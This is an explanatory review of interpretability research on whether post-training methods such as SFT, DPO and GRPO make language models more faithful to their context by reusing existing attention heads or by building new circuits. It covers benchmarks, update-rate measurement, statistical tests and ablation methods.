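# Does post-training make a model more faithful to its context by building new circuits or by reusing attention heads it already had?

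## Context faithfulness, attention heads and the question of reuse

A knowledge conflict arises when a language model's context, the text in its prompt, contradicts something the model learned in training. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard example, in which the prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital of France. The model can answer London, which comes from the context, or Paris, which comes from memory. Memory here means the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed while the model runs.

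Context faithfulness, which some papers call context grounding, means answering from the supplied text when it conflicts with what the model memorised. The faithful answer here is London, so an answer can be faithful and still be wrong. Researchers use a false statement because, if the prompt gave Paris as the capital, the model would answer Paris from either source and they could not tell which one it had used.

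Whether the model should answer London depends on the task. Many applications put retrieved documents in the prompt because the model's memory may be out of date, so a model that answers from memory defeats the purpose. But documents can also contain misinformation. Minder and colleagues describe a conversation in which the model needs both to rely on the context and to question it. A user pastes in a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument, which the model should take from the article. The user then asks for criticisms of that argument, and the model should not treat the article as settled fact when it answers.

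Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Post-training is everything that comes after, and some of it makes a model follow its context more often. In the most direct study so far, *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) ask whether such training builds new machinery or strengthens machinery that was there before. The question has no definite meaning until "machinery" is defined, which requires describing the model's internal parts.

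### What an attention head reads and writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, or list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that appears often in this literature, each vector has 1,536 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (28 in this model), and each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and a late layer can use what any earlier layer added.

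After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. For the France prompt, we can compare the two answers by subtracting the logit of "Paris" from the logit of "London". If the difference is positive, the model is more likely to answer "London" than "Paris".

Two kinds of component do the work in each layer. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) processes each position of the text separately. Attention heads move information between positions, and without them the final position could contain no trace of the word "London" further back. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads in each layer, 336 in all. The output of one head at position $i$ is

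$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, for instance at the token "London". The head reads a shorter vector, which a learned matrix $W_V$ extracts from $x_j$. The attention from position $i$ to position $j$ is $A_{ij}$, a number between 0 and 1. For each $i$, these numbers sum to 1 over all $j$, and the head uses them as weights to add up the shorter vectors. A second learned matrix, $W_O$, expands this weighted sum back to full length. The head writes the result, $h(x)_i$, which the layer adds to the residual stream at position $i$.

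The attention numbers themselves come from two further matrices. $W_Q$ makes a "query" vector from $x_i$, and $W_K$ makes a "key" vector from each $x_j$. The head multiplies the query with each key to get a single number for how well they match, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into proportions. (Most implementations also divide by a constant before this step, and models of this kind attend only to the current position and earlier ones.)

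A head therefore has two separable parts, a point Elhage and colleagues emphasise. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it carries over and in what form. Suppose that at the last position of the France prompt a head puts most of its attention on "London", and that its $W_V$ and $W_O$ turn the London vector into one that raises the London logit. That head pushes the output towards the context answer, while other heads and MLP blocks push it towards Paris. All of them write into the same sum, so to a first approximation their effects add up.

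### From heads to circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a sparse part of a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge joins two nodes when the output of one can reach the other through the residual stream.

The textbook example of one attention head depending on another is the pair described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The first head copies information about the previous token into each token's vector. The second head, in a later layer, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. Given the text "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is", such a pair would promote "London", because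 "London" followed "is" the last time. The second head can attend to the right token only because the first has already marked "London" as the token after "is". This dependence is an edge in the circuit, and it runs through the second head's keys. In other circuits, an earlier head may feed a later one's queries or values.

Real models may not settle conflicts this way, and working out a complete circuit takes a lot of work. An easier goal is to find a causal head set, the few heads whose ablation (replacing the head's output with zero or an average) changes the behaviour most. Gupta and Gupta explicitly claim only to have found such a set.

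### What post-training trains on

The three methods that matter here differ in the data they need, and the France prompt can serve for each.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts with target answers, adjusting the weights so that the model gives each target a higher probability. If the target for the France prompt is "London", the prompt is an example of following the context. An ordinary question whose supporting text agrees with the model's memory doesn't show which to follow when they conflict, and an SFT dataset may consist entirely of such questions.

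Direct preference optimization (DPO) requires two answers to each prompt, one preferred and one rejected, say "London" and "Paris". Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to score answers and then optimised the language model against its scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. Training directly raises the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and a weight on each example keeps the model from degenerating. When both answers are single tokens, the log probability of "London" minus that of "Paris" equals the logit difference from above, because the normalising term cancels. DPO on conflict pairs therefore directly changes the logit difference that determines which of the two answers the model favours.

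Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates a group of answers to each prompt (eight, in Gupta and Gupta's runs) and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. For example, if two of the eight answers are London and the rule favours London, those two become more probable. If all eight are Paris, they get the same score, so training has no answer to reinforce for that prompt. The rule may instead reward something else, such as accuracy on questions without any conflict.

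Each of these methods sets a target for the model's output rather than for any particular component, and training adjusts the weights in whatever direction brings the output closer to that target. The methods also add no components. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 336 attention heads both before and after training. A "new circuit" can therefore only mean that heads which did not affect the output on the France prompt now do, or that heads feed into one another in new ways.

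### Four ways to produce the same gain

As a made-up example, suppose that before post-training a handful of heads together add 2 to the London-minus-Paris difference, while everything else in the model subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the model answers Paris. After post-training the total is +1, so it answers London. The question is how post-training raised the total by 2.

The same heads may contribute more, going from 2 to 4, either because they attend more to "London" or because they write a longer vector when they attend to it. Weakening the heads that promote Paris would have much the same effect. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, call this kind of reweighting gating.

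Another possibility is that the original handful of heads still adds 2 to this difference, and a few heads that used to add nothing to it supply the rest.

Another possibility is that post-training reuses the same heads but changes how they interact with other components. An earlier layer may now write something into the residual stream that makes a head's query match "London" better, so the head attends differently although none of its own four matrices has changed. Or the head may write the same vector as before, and a later component may respond to it more strongly.

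Finally, the old heads' contribution may fall to zero while other heads contribute the whole 4. This is the clearest case of a new circuit, and the only one that Pandere and colleagues call rewiring.

Their paper turns a similar scheme into a decision rule, fixed before they looked at the data. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. An overlap above 0.6 counts as high and one below 0.3 as low. For two lists of ten heads, high overlap means at least eight in common and low overlap means at most four. The first step is to check whether behaviour changed much, since otherwise there is nothing to explain. If it did, high overlap of heads means gating, and the overlap of edges then shows whether the wiring was also preserved. Low overlap of both heads and edges means rewiring.

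The rule doesn't cover the case where new heads join the old ones, and a fixed-length ranking handles that case badly. Strong new heads push old ones out of the top ten, even though the old heads may be working exactly as before. If the new heads are weak, they fall below the cut-off and the overlap looks perfect. Head overlap alone cannot distinguish the four possibilities, so researchers combine it with other tests.

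One of those tests switches off everything in the post-trained model except the old circuit, meaning the components that mattered before post-training, and measures how well the model still performs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which concerns the loss of earlier skills rather than knowledge conflicts, defines the score as $F(C|M)/F(M)$, which is the performance of model $M$ with only circuit $C$ active, divided by the performance of the whole model. A value near 1 means the circuit recovers most of the behaviour. This ratio is also called "faithfulness", but it doesn't measure how well a model follows its context.

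Cross-model patching replaces the output of a head in the earlier model with the output of the same head in the post-trained model, on the same prompt. Steering works on the residual stream as a whole. The researcher averages the stream over cases where the earlier model followed the context, then subtracts the average over cases where it followed memory. Adding the resulting direction while the model runs should make it follow the context more, and subtracting it should make it follow the context less.

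| What training did | Head overlap | Old circuit run in the new model | Old heads' new outputs patched into the earlier model | Steering with the earlier model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same heads act more strongly | High | Recovers most of the new behaviour | Carry most of the gain | Adding it imitates the gain; subtracting it removes the gain |
| Other heads join them | Partial, or high if newcomers rank below the cut-off | Recovers part | Carry part; the newcomers' outputs carry the rest | Subtracting it removes part, or more if newcomers write along it |
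| Same heads, different inputs or readers | High for heads, lower for edges | Recovers the behaviour only if the test keeps the new connections | Carry the gain if inputs changed; little if readers changed | Depends on whether later layers still respond to it in the same way |
| Different heads take over | Low | Recovers little | Carry little | Little effect on the gain, unless the new heads write along it |

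The patching entry for changed connections has two parts because a patch transplants a head's output, which already reflects the inputs the head received. If the change was upstream of the head, the patch carries its effect into the earlier model. If the change was downstream, the patch has little effect because the earlier model's later layers still respond to the head's output in the old way.

Steering has a different limitation. The residual stream is a sum, so it doesn't show which components contributed what. Two entirely different sets of heads could write along the same direction and produce the same steering results. A shared direction is therefore good evidence that two models use a common signal, but much weaker evidence that the same heads produce it.

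High overlap can also mislead, because some heads may be so generally useful that they appear in the causal set for any task. Finding them in both models is then only weak evidence about knowledge conflicts. Li and Subramani treat specificity as a separate requirement, meaning that a task's circuit should differ from the circuits of unrelated tasks. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison with some other task. A training run could also combine more than one of the four routes.

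### Which model counts as the base

"Base" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the pretrained model, which has been trained only on next-token prediction, or it can mean the starting checkpoint to which a study applies its own training. The starting checkpoint is frequently an instruction-tuned model that has already had plenty of post-training, so the statement that the heads were already in the base model is often not a claim about pretraining. Pandere and colleagues use the word in the first sense and compare pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. Gupta and Gupta use it in the second sense, and say so. Minder and colleagues likewise fine-tune models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

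Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) shows how much prior training can go unnoticed in a starting checkpoint. The team releases pretrained and instruction-tuned versions separately. The instruction-tuned versions went through SFT on more than a million examples, then DPO, then GRPO. Some of the SFT data consists of questions about tables and other structured material, with the answer in the prompt.

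Suppose a researcher finds a head in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that promotes the context answer, trains the model further with DPO, and finds the same head again. The new DPO run has reused the head. But the head may owe its role to Qwen Team's own SFT or DPO, in which case earlier post-training built it. The researcher can only tell by checking the pretrained version. The step from the pretrained to the instruction-tuned version and the step from there to the further-trained version need separate comparisons, because a result for one doesn't establish what happened in the other.

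Even the pretrained Qwen2.5 learned partly from text that post-trained models had written or selected. Qwen Team used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model of the previous generation, to write some of the pretraining data, and used other instruction-tuned models to filter and balance the rest. The attention heads in the pretrained model therefore arose from next-token prediction, but they don't show what training on raw human text alone would produce.

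## Measuring a gain that needs explaining

Before comparing attention heads, Gupta and Gupta check whether training changed the model's behaviour. They train nine models from the same checkpoint, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each with a different recipe, and measure how often each model follows a false statement in its prompt.

### Two passes over CounterFact

The false statements come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test their method for changing a single fact in a model's weights. Each record pairs a true fact with a false one, for example that Pierre Curie worked in physics and that he worked in medicine. Meng and colleagues chose false answers that scored low compared with the true ones before the edit, which also makes the records useful for studying knowledge conflicts. *CUB*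 (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also uses CounterFact, to benchmark techniques for getting models to use their context.

Gupta and Gupta run each record twice. In the closed-book pass, the prompt is only "Pierre Curie's area of work is", and the model generates up to eight tokens. If it gives the true answer, the record counts as known. Without a stored answer, there is no conflict between memory and context, so a model that answered "medicine" would show only that it can copy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave the true answer for 1,089 of the 4,000 records.

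In the conflict pass, the prompt becomes "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. Pierre Curie's area of work is", and the model writes up to 24 tokens. A program then searches the output for the context answer and the memorised answer. The main measure is the update rate, the share of decided answers that follow the context:

$$\text{update rate} = \frac{N_{\text{context}}}{N_{\text{context}} + N_{\text{memory}}}$$

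Suppose a model knows ten items and, in the conflict pass, gives the context answer on five, the memorised answer on three and something else on two. Its update rate is 5/8, or .625. If training changes those counts to seven, two and one, the rate rises to 7/9, or .778. But if training changes them to five, one and four, the rate rises even further, to 5/6 or .833, although the model follows the context on no more items than before. It has only stopped giving the memorised answer. An update rate is therefore easier to trust when the number of undecided answers stays about the same. (Gupta and Gupta switch to a different measure when they alter a model's activations, because doing so can change which answers count as decided.)

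They compute the known set once, from the starting checkpoint, and reuse this "frozen known set" for every model trained from that checkpoint. If each trained model had its own set, a recipe that made the model forget some facts would also remove those facts from its test, and two update rates could differ only because they covered different items. With a frozen set, however, a trained model may no longer know some of the 1,089 facts, and answering those items from the context doesn't show that the model overrode its memory.

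### Where the DPO and SFT recipes come from

The DPO arm follows the method in *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced a benchmark called ConFiQA. Bi and colleagues took facts about popular people, places and things from Wikidata, a public database, because they expected models to remember these well. ChatGPT-4 wrote a passage containing each true fact, and Bi and colleagues replaced the answer throughout with another entity of the same type. In one example, Bobby Moore, the English footballer, becomes a citizen of the United States.

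ConFiQA has three parts with 6,000 questions each. The simplest, QA, asks about one altered fact. Questions in the other two require chaining two to four facts, and the passage alters either one of them (MR, for multi-hop reasoning) or all of them (MC, for multi-conflicts). The Bobby Moore example belongs to MC, so its passage also gives the United States a false president, Željko Komšić. The question asks who is head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. The faithful answer is Komšić, and the stubborn answer, from memory, is Charles III.

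Each question thus supplies a preference pair. Bi and colleagues write out a short chain of reasoning to the faithful answer and another to the stubborn answer, and train the model to prefer the faithful one. For each pair, the standard DPO loss depends on how far training has moved the two responses:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_{\text{faithful}} - \Delta_{\text{stubborn}})\big)$$

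Each $\Delta$ is the log probability of a response under the model in training, minus its log probability under a fixed copy of the starting checkpoint. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from that copy, and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training the model and the copy are identical, so both $\Delta$s are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the faithful response then gains 2 in log probability while the stubborn one loses 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5 as in Gupta and Gupta's runs, the loss on that pair falls to 0.20.

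In the original results on the QA part, the share of answers that matched the context rose from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama2-7B-chat. SFT on the same faithful responses, without the stubborn ones for contrast, raised the Qwen model's share only to 24.8%. Bi and colleagues conclude that a model trained with SFT doesn't generalise the aim of following the context.

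Earlier work makes SFT look better. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) introduced knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), an SFT recipe that mixes four kinds of context. When the context supports an answer, whether true or false, that answer is the target. When the context is irrelevant or empty, the target is the answer the pretrained model gave from memory. The model therefore has to judge whether a passage answers the question before relying on it. Li and colleagues tested KAFT on questions that all five of their pretrained models could answer closed-book, a forerunner of the known set. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 24 times higher at following false contexts after KAFT than after ordinary fine-tuning on question answering.

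Li and colleagues also found that SFT can improve context following without conflicts in the training data. Ordinary question-answering datasets include many passages that don't contain the answer, and fine-tuning on them rewards the model for ignoring the passage. After this kind of training, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM followed false contexts 15% of the time. The figure was 33% when the training data still had no counterfactual examples but used a stricter filter for relevant passages, with memory answers as targets for the rest. Leaving out the noisiest dataset as well raised it to 52%. Part of the gain from SFT on conflict data could therefore come from ordinary practice at reading passages, and measuring that part requires a second run without the conflicts.

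### Nine arms from one checkpoint

Gupta and Gupta include such a run. Their three SFT arms are a KAFT-style mixture, a conflict SFT arm (78% conflict examples and 22% standard question answering), and a matched control trained on question answering without conflicts. The difference between conflict SFT and its control estimates the effect of the conflict examples.

Five arms use GRPO, four of them on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset whose passages don't contradict the facts stored in the model. The first of these four rewards word overlap with the correct answer, measured by token F1. The second keeps that reward but changes the prompt to emphasise the evidence. The third adds a reward for citing the right passages, and the fourth adds one for answers that become more probable once the context is present, $\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, context}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid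 \text{question})$. The fifth GRPO arm is the only one of the five that trains on conflicts, and it rewards the false answer in the context. The ninth arm uses DPO on 4,500 ConFiQA pairs.

| Training arm | Update rate | Change from start, one run | Mean change over four runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | .558 | | |
| GRPO, answer reward | .569 | +.011 | +.006 (−.000 to +.012) |
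| GRPO, evidence prompt | .595 | +.036 | +.017 (−.008 to +.041) |
| GRPO, citation reward | .563 | +.004 | |
| GRPO, context-use reward | .577 | +.018 | |
| GRPO on conflicts | .566 | +.008 | |
| SFT without conflicts (control) | .583 | +.025 | |
| SFT, KAFT mixture | .602 | +.044 | +.047 (+.041 to +.054) |
| SFT on conflicts | .620 | +.062 | +.063 |
| DPO | .646 | +.087 | +.092 (+.084 to +.099) |

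These results come from the 1,089 frozen CounterFact items. If the model gave a decided answer to every item, conflict SFT's gain of .062 would mean a net 68 more answers that follow the context.

The control shows that only part of that gain comes from training on conflicts. Over four runs with different random seeds, conflict SFT beat the starting checkpoint by .063 and the control by .044 (95% interval .034 to .055). SFT without conflicts produced the other .019, about 30% of the total. DPO has no equivalent control, such as a run on preference pairs without a conflict, so its +.087 may also include some effect of training in general.

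### How sure the differences are

Because every arm answers the same items, Gupta and Gupta can use McNemar's test, which counts only the items where two models differ. If training had no effect, those items would be as likely to switch from memory to context as the other way. Suppose 12 items switch to context and 2 switch to memory. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, so p = .013. If 55 switch to context and 45 to memory, the net gain is still ten items, but p = .37 and the gain could easily be chance. The test gives p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for conflict SFT and 1.0 × 10⁻¹³ for DPO.

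McNemar's test compares two particular models, though, and gives little evidence about whether the recipe would work again with another random seed. For example, the GRPO arm with the evidence prompt gained .036 in a single run, with a p-value of .007, or .035 after correcting for the five GRPO variants tested. Over four seeds, its mean gain was only .017, and the interval included zero. The three GRPO variants with no repeat runs each gained less than .02.

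An interval that includes zero doesn't prove there is no effect, since a small or noisy experiment would produce one too. Gupta and Gupta therefore also run an equivalence test, which starts by assuming an effect of at least .044 in either direction, rather than no effect. It uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain that large and the other to rule out a loss that large. The researcher can call the effect smaller than the .044 margin only if both tests succeed. Both GRPO variants with repeat runs pass, at p = .0001 for the answer reward and p = .0197 for the evidence prompt.

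The margin of .044 is the gain of conflict SFT over its control, so the test shows only that these two variants gained less than .044, not that they gained nothing. The evidence-prompt arm's interval reaches .041, so that arm would have failed the test with any margin below .041.

The answer-reward GRPO runs improved the skill they rewarded, answering questions from passages, and raised token F1 on HotpotQA from .442 to .563. They hardly changed which source the model followed in a conflict, possibly because the eight sampled answers to a prompt often earned identical rewards. The same recipe also barely moved the update rate in larger and different models. The rate changed by −.002 on average over four runs of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and from .596 to .598 in one run of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

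The question of mechanism mainly concerns the DPO and SFT arms, which became more faithful to their context. The GRPO models' behaviour barely changed, so we would expect to find the same attention heads in them as in the starting checkpoint.

### Near the ceiling on one dataset

DPO's most striking results are on ConFiQA, where Gupta and Gupta also trained and tested larger models and other model families. On the QA part, DPO raised the update rate from .586 to .964 for the 1.5B model, from .362 to .961 for Qwen2.5-3B, from .446 to .969 for Qwen2.5-7B, from .492 to .980 for Llama-3.2-3B and from .586 to .942 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The gains differ mainly because the models had different update rates before training, and all of them ended between .942 and .980. The gains were nearly identical across four seeds for the 1.5B model and across four for Qwen2.5-3B, while the other three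 models had one run each.

But the DPO pairs come from ConFiQA too, so the test questions have the same kind of passage and altered fact as the examples that taught the model to prefer the context. To see how far the gain extends, Gupta and Gupta also use the benchmark *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024). Its counterfactual task has about 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions. For each question, a language model wrote a passage of several paragraphs with made-up evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic.

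| Dataset, DPO at 1.5B | Before | After | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (QA part) | .586 | .964 | +.378 | 91% |
| CounterFact | .558 | .646 | +.087 | 20% |
| FaithEval | .684 | .716 | +.032 | 10% |

The last column divides the gain by the distance from the starting rate to 1. DPO closed nine tenths of that distance on ConFiQA but only one tenth on FaithEval. The small FaithEval gain therefore can't be explained by the model already following the context so often that it had little room to improve. On FaithEval, DPO isn't clearly better than conflict SFT, which reached .705 at 1.5B. In Llama-3.2-3B, conflict SFT was slightly ahead, at .784 against .779, but Gupta and Gupta make no claim about the order because it changes with how the program reads the answer letter.

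The .964 therefore measures how well DPO taught this kind of question, and is a poor estimate of how faithful the model became in general. Still, familiarity with the dataset may not explain all of the ConFiQA gain. In Bi and colleagues' experiments, Context-DPO also took Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 54.8% to 92.5% on altered passages from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries that supplied none of the training pairs. The KAFT mixture reached an update rate of .904 on ConFiQA in Gupta and Gupta's tests, although only 52 answers were decided, 47 of them for the context. Answers on ConFiQA may be easier to shift toward the context than answers on the other two datasets. The formats also differ. ConFiQA prompts ask for a short phrase, FaithEval asks for a letter, and CounterFact prompts are bare text to continue, so these results can't separate the effect of familiar content from the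 effect of format.

### Limits of the measurement

The nine arms are complete training recipes that differ in more than their objective. Each SFT arm makes two passes over 1,500 examples, while DPO makes three passes over 4,500 pairs, so DPO sees 4.5 times as many training items, counting repeats, and its data are also different. DPO's larger gain therefore doesn't show that preference training is inherently better than SFT at producing faithfulness. Any later difference in attention heads between the two arms could likewise come from the data as much as from the objective.

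The update rate also measures only part of faithfulness, because it can't distinguish a model that evaluates the evidence in its context from one that repeats whatever it has just read. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) defines faithfulness over pairs of contexts, requiring the model to answer when given the one with enough information and abstain when given the one without. Ming and colleagues' results suggest that a model can do the first well and the second badly. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 75.8% when the passage contained the answer and 7.4% when the right response was to say that it didn't. Li and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning only on relevant passages made models worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. The update rate could rise alongside either of these failures.

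There is a more basic problem with how the program scores answers. It looks for words, so an output that answers "physics" and then rambles on to mention medicine contains both answers. To check it, Gupta and Gupta had a larger language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judge which answer each of 400 outputs had committed to. The program and the judge chose the same one of four labels (context, memory, both or neither) 65.2% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

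$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was .507, which is usually considered moderate. That value implies a chance agreement of about .29. Some of the 400 outputs came from models with altered activations. Those outputs are harder to score, and agreement was higher on ordinary ones.

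The judge seems to label outputs better than the program does. One author labelled 100 outputs without seeing either automatic label, including 60 chosen because the program and judge disagreed. On those 60, the author agreed with the judge 39 times, with the program 14 times and with neither 7 times. Only one person did this labelling, but it gives little reason to accept the program's absolute rates as accurate.

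A gain can survive errors in the absolute rates if the errors affect both models about equally. There is direct evidence that the DPO gain does, because the share of answers the judge labelled as following the context rose from .45 to .61 on CounterFact and from .46 to .70 on ConFiQA. (The .70 isn't directly comparable with .964, because the update rate leaves out undecided answers.) The SFT gains are smaller and would be easier to produce by accident. For instance, if conflict SFT made the model stop sooner after its answer, the program would find fewer stray mentions of the memorised answer even if the model followed the context no more often. Gupta and Gupta did not repeat the SFT and GRPO comparisons with the judge, so those rely on word matching alone.

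## Finding the heads one model relies on

To tell whether DPO or SFT reused the attention heads of the starting checkpoint, we first need to know which heads the checkpoint relied on. The usual method is to run one model on conflict prompts, remove each head in turn, and rank the heads by how much removing them weakens the context answer. The ranking depends on the prompts, the score, and what "removing" a head means.

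### Removing one head at a time

Researchers first check which facts the model knows, as Gupta and Gupta did with their frozen known set. This check is easy to get wrong. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 CounterFact prompts per model in the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They reported that the model always completed the sentence correctly when the false statement was left out. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reran the check in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model, ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. The main findings for that model still held after they filtered the prompts properly.

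Ortu and colleagues also kept only items whose two answers are each a single token. A researcher can then compare the answers by reading their logits at the last position of the prompt, without generating any text.

The usual score is the logit difference between the context answer and the memorised one. For a head $h$, the average drop over $N$ prompts is

$$\text{drop}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[(z_{\text{context}} - z_{\text{memory}}) - (z^{-h}_{\text{context}} - z^{-h}_{\text{memory}})\Big]$$

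where $z$ is a logit on prompt $n$ in the intact model and $z^{-h}$ is the same logit with the head removed. The table below uses invented logits for one prompt, "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is", and five imaginary heads.

| Head removed | London | Paris | London minus Paris | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 12.0 | +2.0 | |
| A | 11.5 | 12.2 | −0.7 | 2.7 |
| B | 13.2 | 12.0 | +1.2 | 0.8 |
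| C | 13.5 | 12.1 | +1.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 14.1 | 10.6 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| E | 11.0 | 9.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| B and C together | 10.9 | 12.1 | −1.2 | 3.2 |

Removing head A lowers the logit difference the most, and the model then answers Paris. Removing D raises the difference, so D was pushing the model towards Paris. Removing E lowers the London logit by 3.0, more than removing A does, but it lowers the Paris logit by the same amount. E may help the model predict that the next word is a city, which would support both answers. A score based only on the London logit would have ranked E first.

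Another possible score is whether the model's top answer changes. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, a tiny intervention can change that answer. If the logit difference goes from −0.05 to +0.05, the answer switches from Paris to London, although London's share of the two cities' combined probability rises only from about 49% to 51%. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) uses the term "ghost heads" for heads that look important by the greedy measure but have almost no effect on the output distribution. The study found them in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B on arithmetic and mathematics problems, so its results don't directly apply to knowledge conflicts. But ghost heads were most common just after the training objective changed, so they could mislead comparisons of models across stages of training. Measuring changes in both the top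 answer and the output distribution exposes them. The logit difference also helps guard against them, since it changes by only 0.1 in this example.

### When other heads fill in

Heads B and C look minor when removed separately, with drops of 0.8 and 0.6. Removing both causes a drop of 3.2, more than twice the sum of those two. One possible reason is that C contributes more when B is missing. Researchers call this self-repair, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) called it the hydra effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes and found that later components compensated for the loss across ordinary training text. The compensation was incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and it sometimes exceeded the loss.

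Disabling heads one at a time underestimates the importance of any head that has a backup, because the backup compensates for the loss. A sign of this self-repair is that disabling the heads together lowers performance by much more than the sum of their individual drops. Testing every combination takes a lot of compute, because a model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs and even more groups of three.

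Researchers test a ranking by removing the top-ranked heads together, preferably on prompts that were not used for the ranking. Some head will come top of any ranking, if only by chance, so they also need to compare the result with removing random heads. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, ran this test on a different behaviour, choosing the right pronoun for a person after the text has mentioned someone else. They ranked heads on 50 prompts and then removed the top ones cumulatively on 50 others. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, removing 11 top-ranked heads cut accuracy from .94 to .16, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by only .07.

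In Llama-3.1-8B, the same procedure reduced accuracy from 1.00 to .96, and using random heads reduced it just as much. The search therefore found no heads that this model particularly depended on. Without the random comparison, the small drop might have looked like evidence that the search had partly worked.

### What goes in the head's place

Ablating an attention head always means replacing its output with another vector, because the model can't run without a value there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists several replacements in use, including zeros, averages and added noise, and notes that researchers haven't agreed on a best practice.

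Zero ablation is the simplest kind of ablation. It needs no extra data and is equivalent to deleting the head from the network. But a head may write nearly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on that constant vector. Zeroing the head then damages the output even if the head carried no information about France or London.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes only the part that varies between prompts. The result depends on which prompts go into the average. If they are all conflict prompts on which the head does the same job, the average can still do part of that job. The average may also be a vector the head would never output on a real prompt.

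Resample ablation avoids that last problem by replacing the head's output with its output on a different prompt, chosen at random. But the replacement carries information from the other prompt. If that prompt gave Madrid as the capital of Italy, the head may now promote Madrid, so the researcher has to average over many replacements to isolate the effect of losing the original information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes using a constant instead, chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible. If a head still looks important under this method, a bad choice of replacement is unlikely to be the reason.

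The choice of ablation method can determine whether a circuit is found. In *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, zero ablation pointed to a circuit made of one head and one internal feature, but mean ablation did not. The post also cites *Optimal ablation for interpretability* as finding that three common methods give importance scores that differ by factors of 3 to 10 on a standard test in which the model must work out who received an object.

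Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) raise the wider problem in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, and Gupta and Gupta follow them in specifying their ablation method. Gupta and Gupta remove whole heads rather than single connections between heads, using both zero and mean ablation at the last position only, on the original conflict prompt. They remove the heads under test and keep the rest of the model, whereas other studies keep the heads under test and remove the rest, and they measure the logit difference. Changing any of these choices could change the ranking, so two studies that find different heads in the same model don't necessarily contradict each other.

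### Patching from a second prompt

Activation patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on a second prompt that differs in a chosen way. The second prompt might say that the capital of France is Rome, or replace "London" with a meaningless token. This tests for one specific piece of information, whereas setting the head's output to zero removes everything the head wrote.

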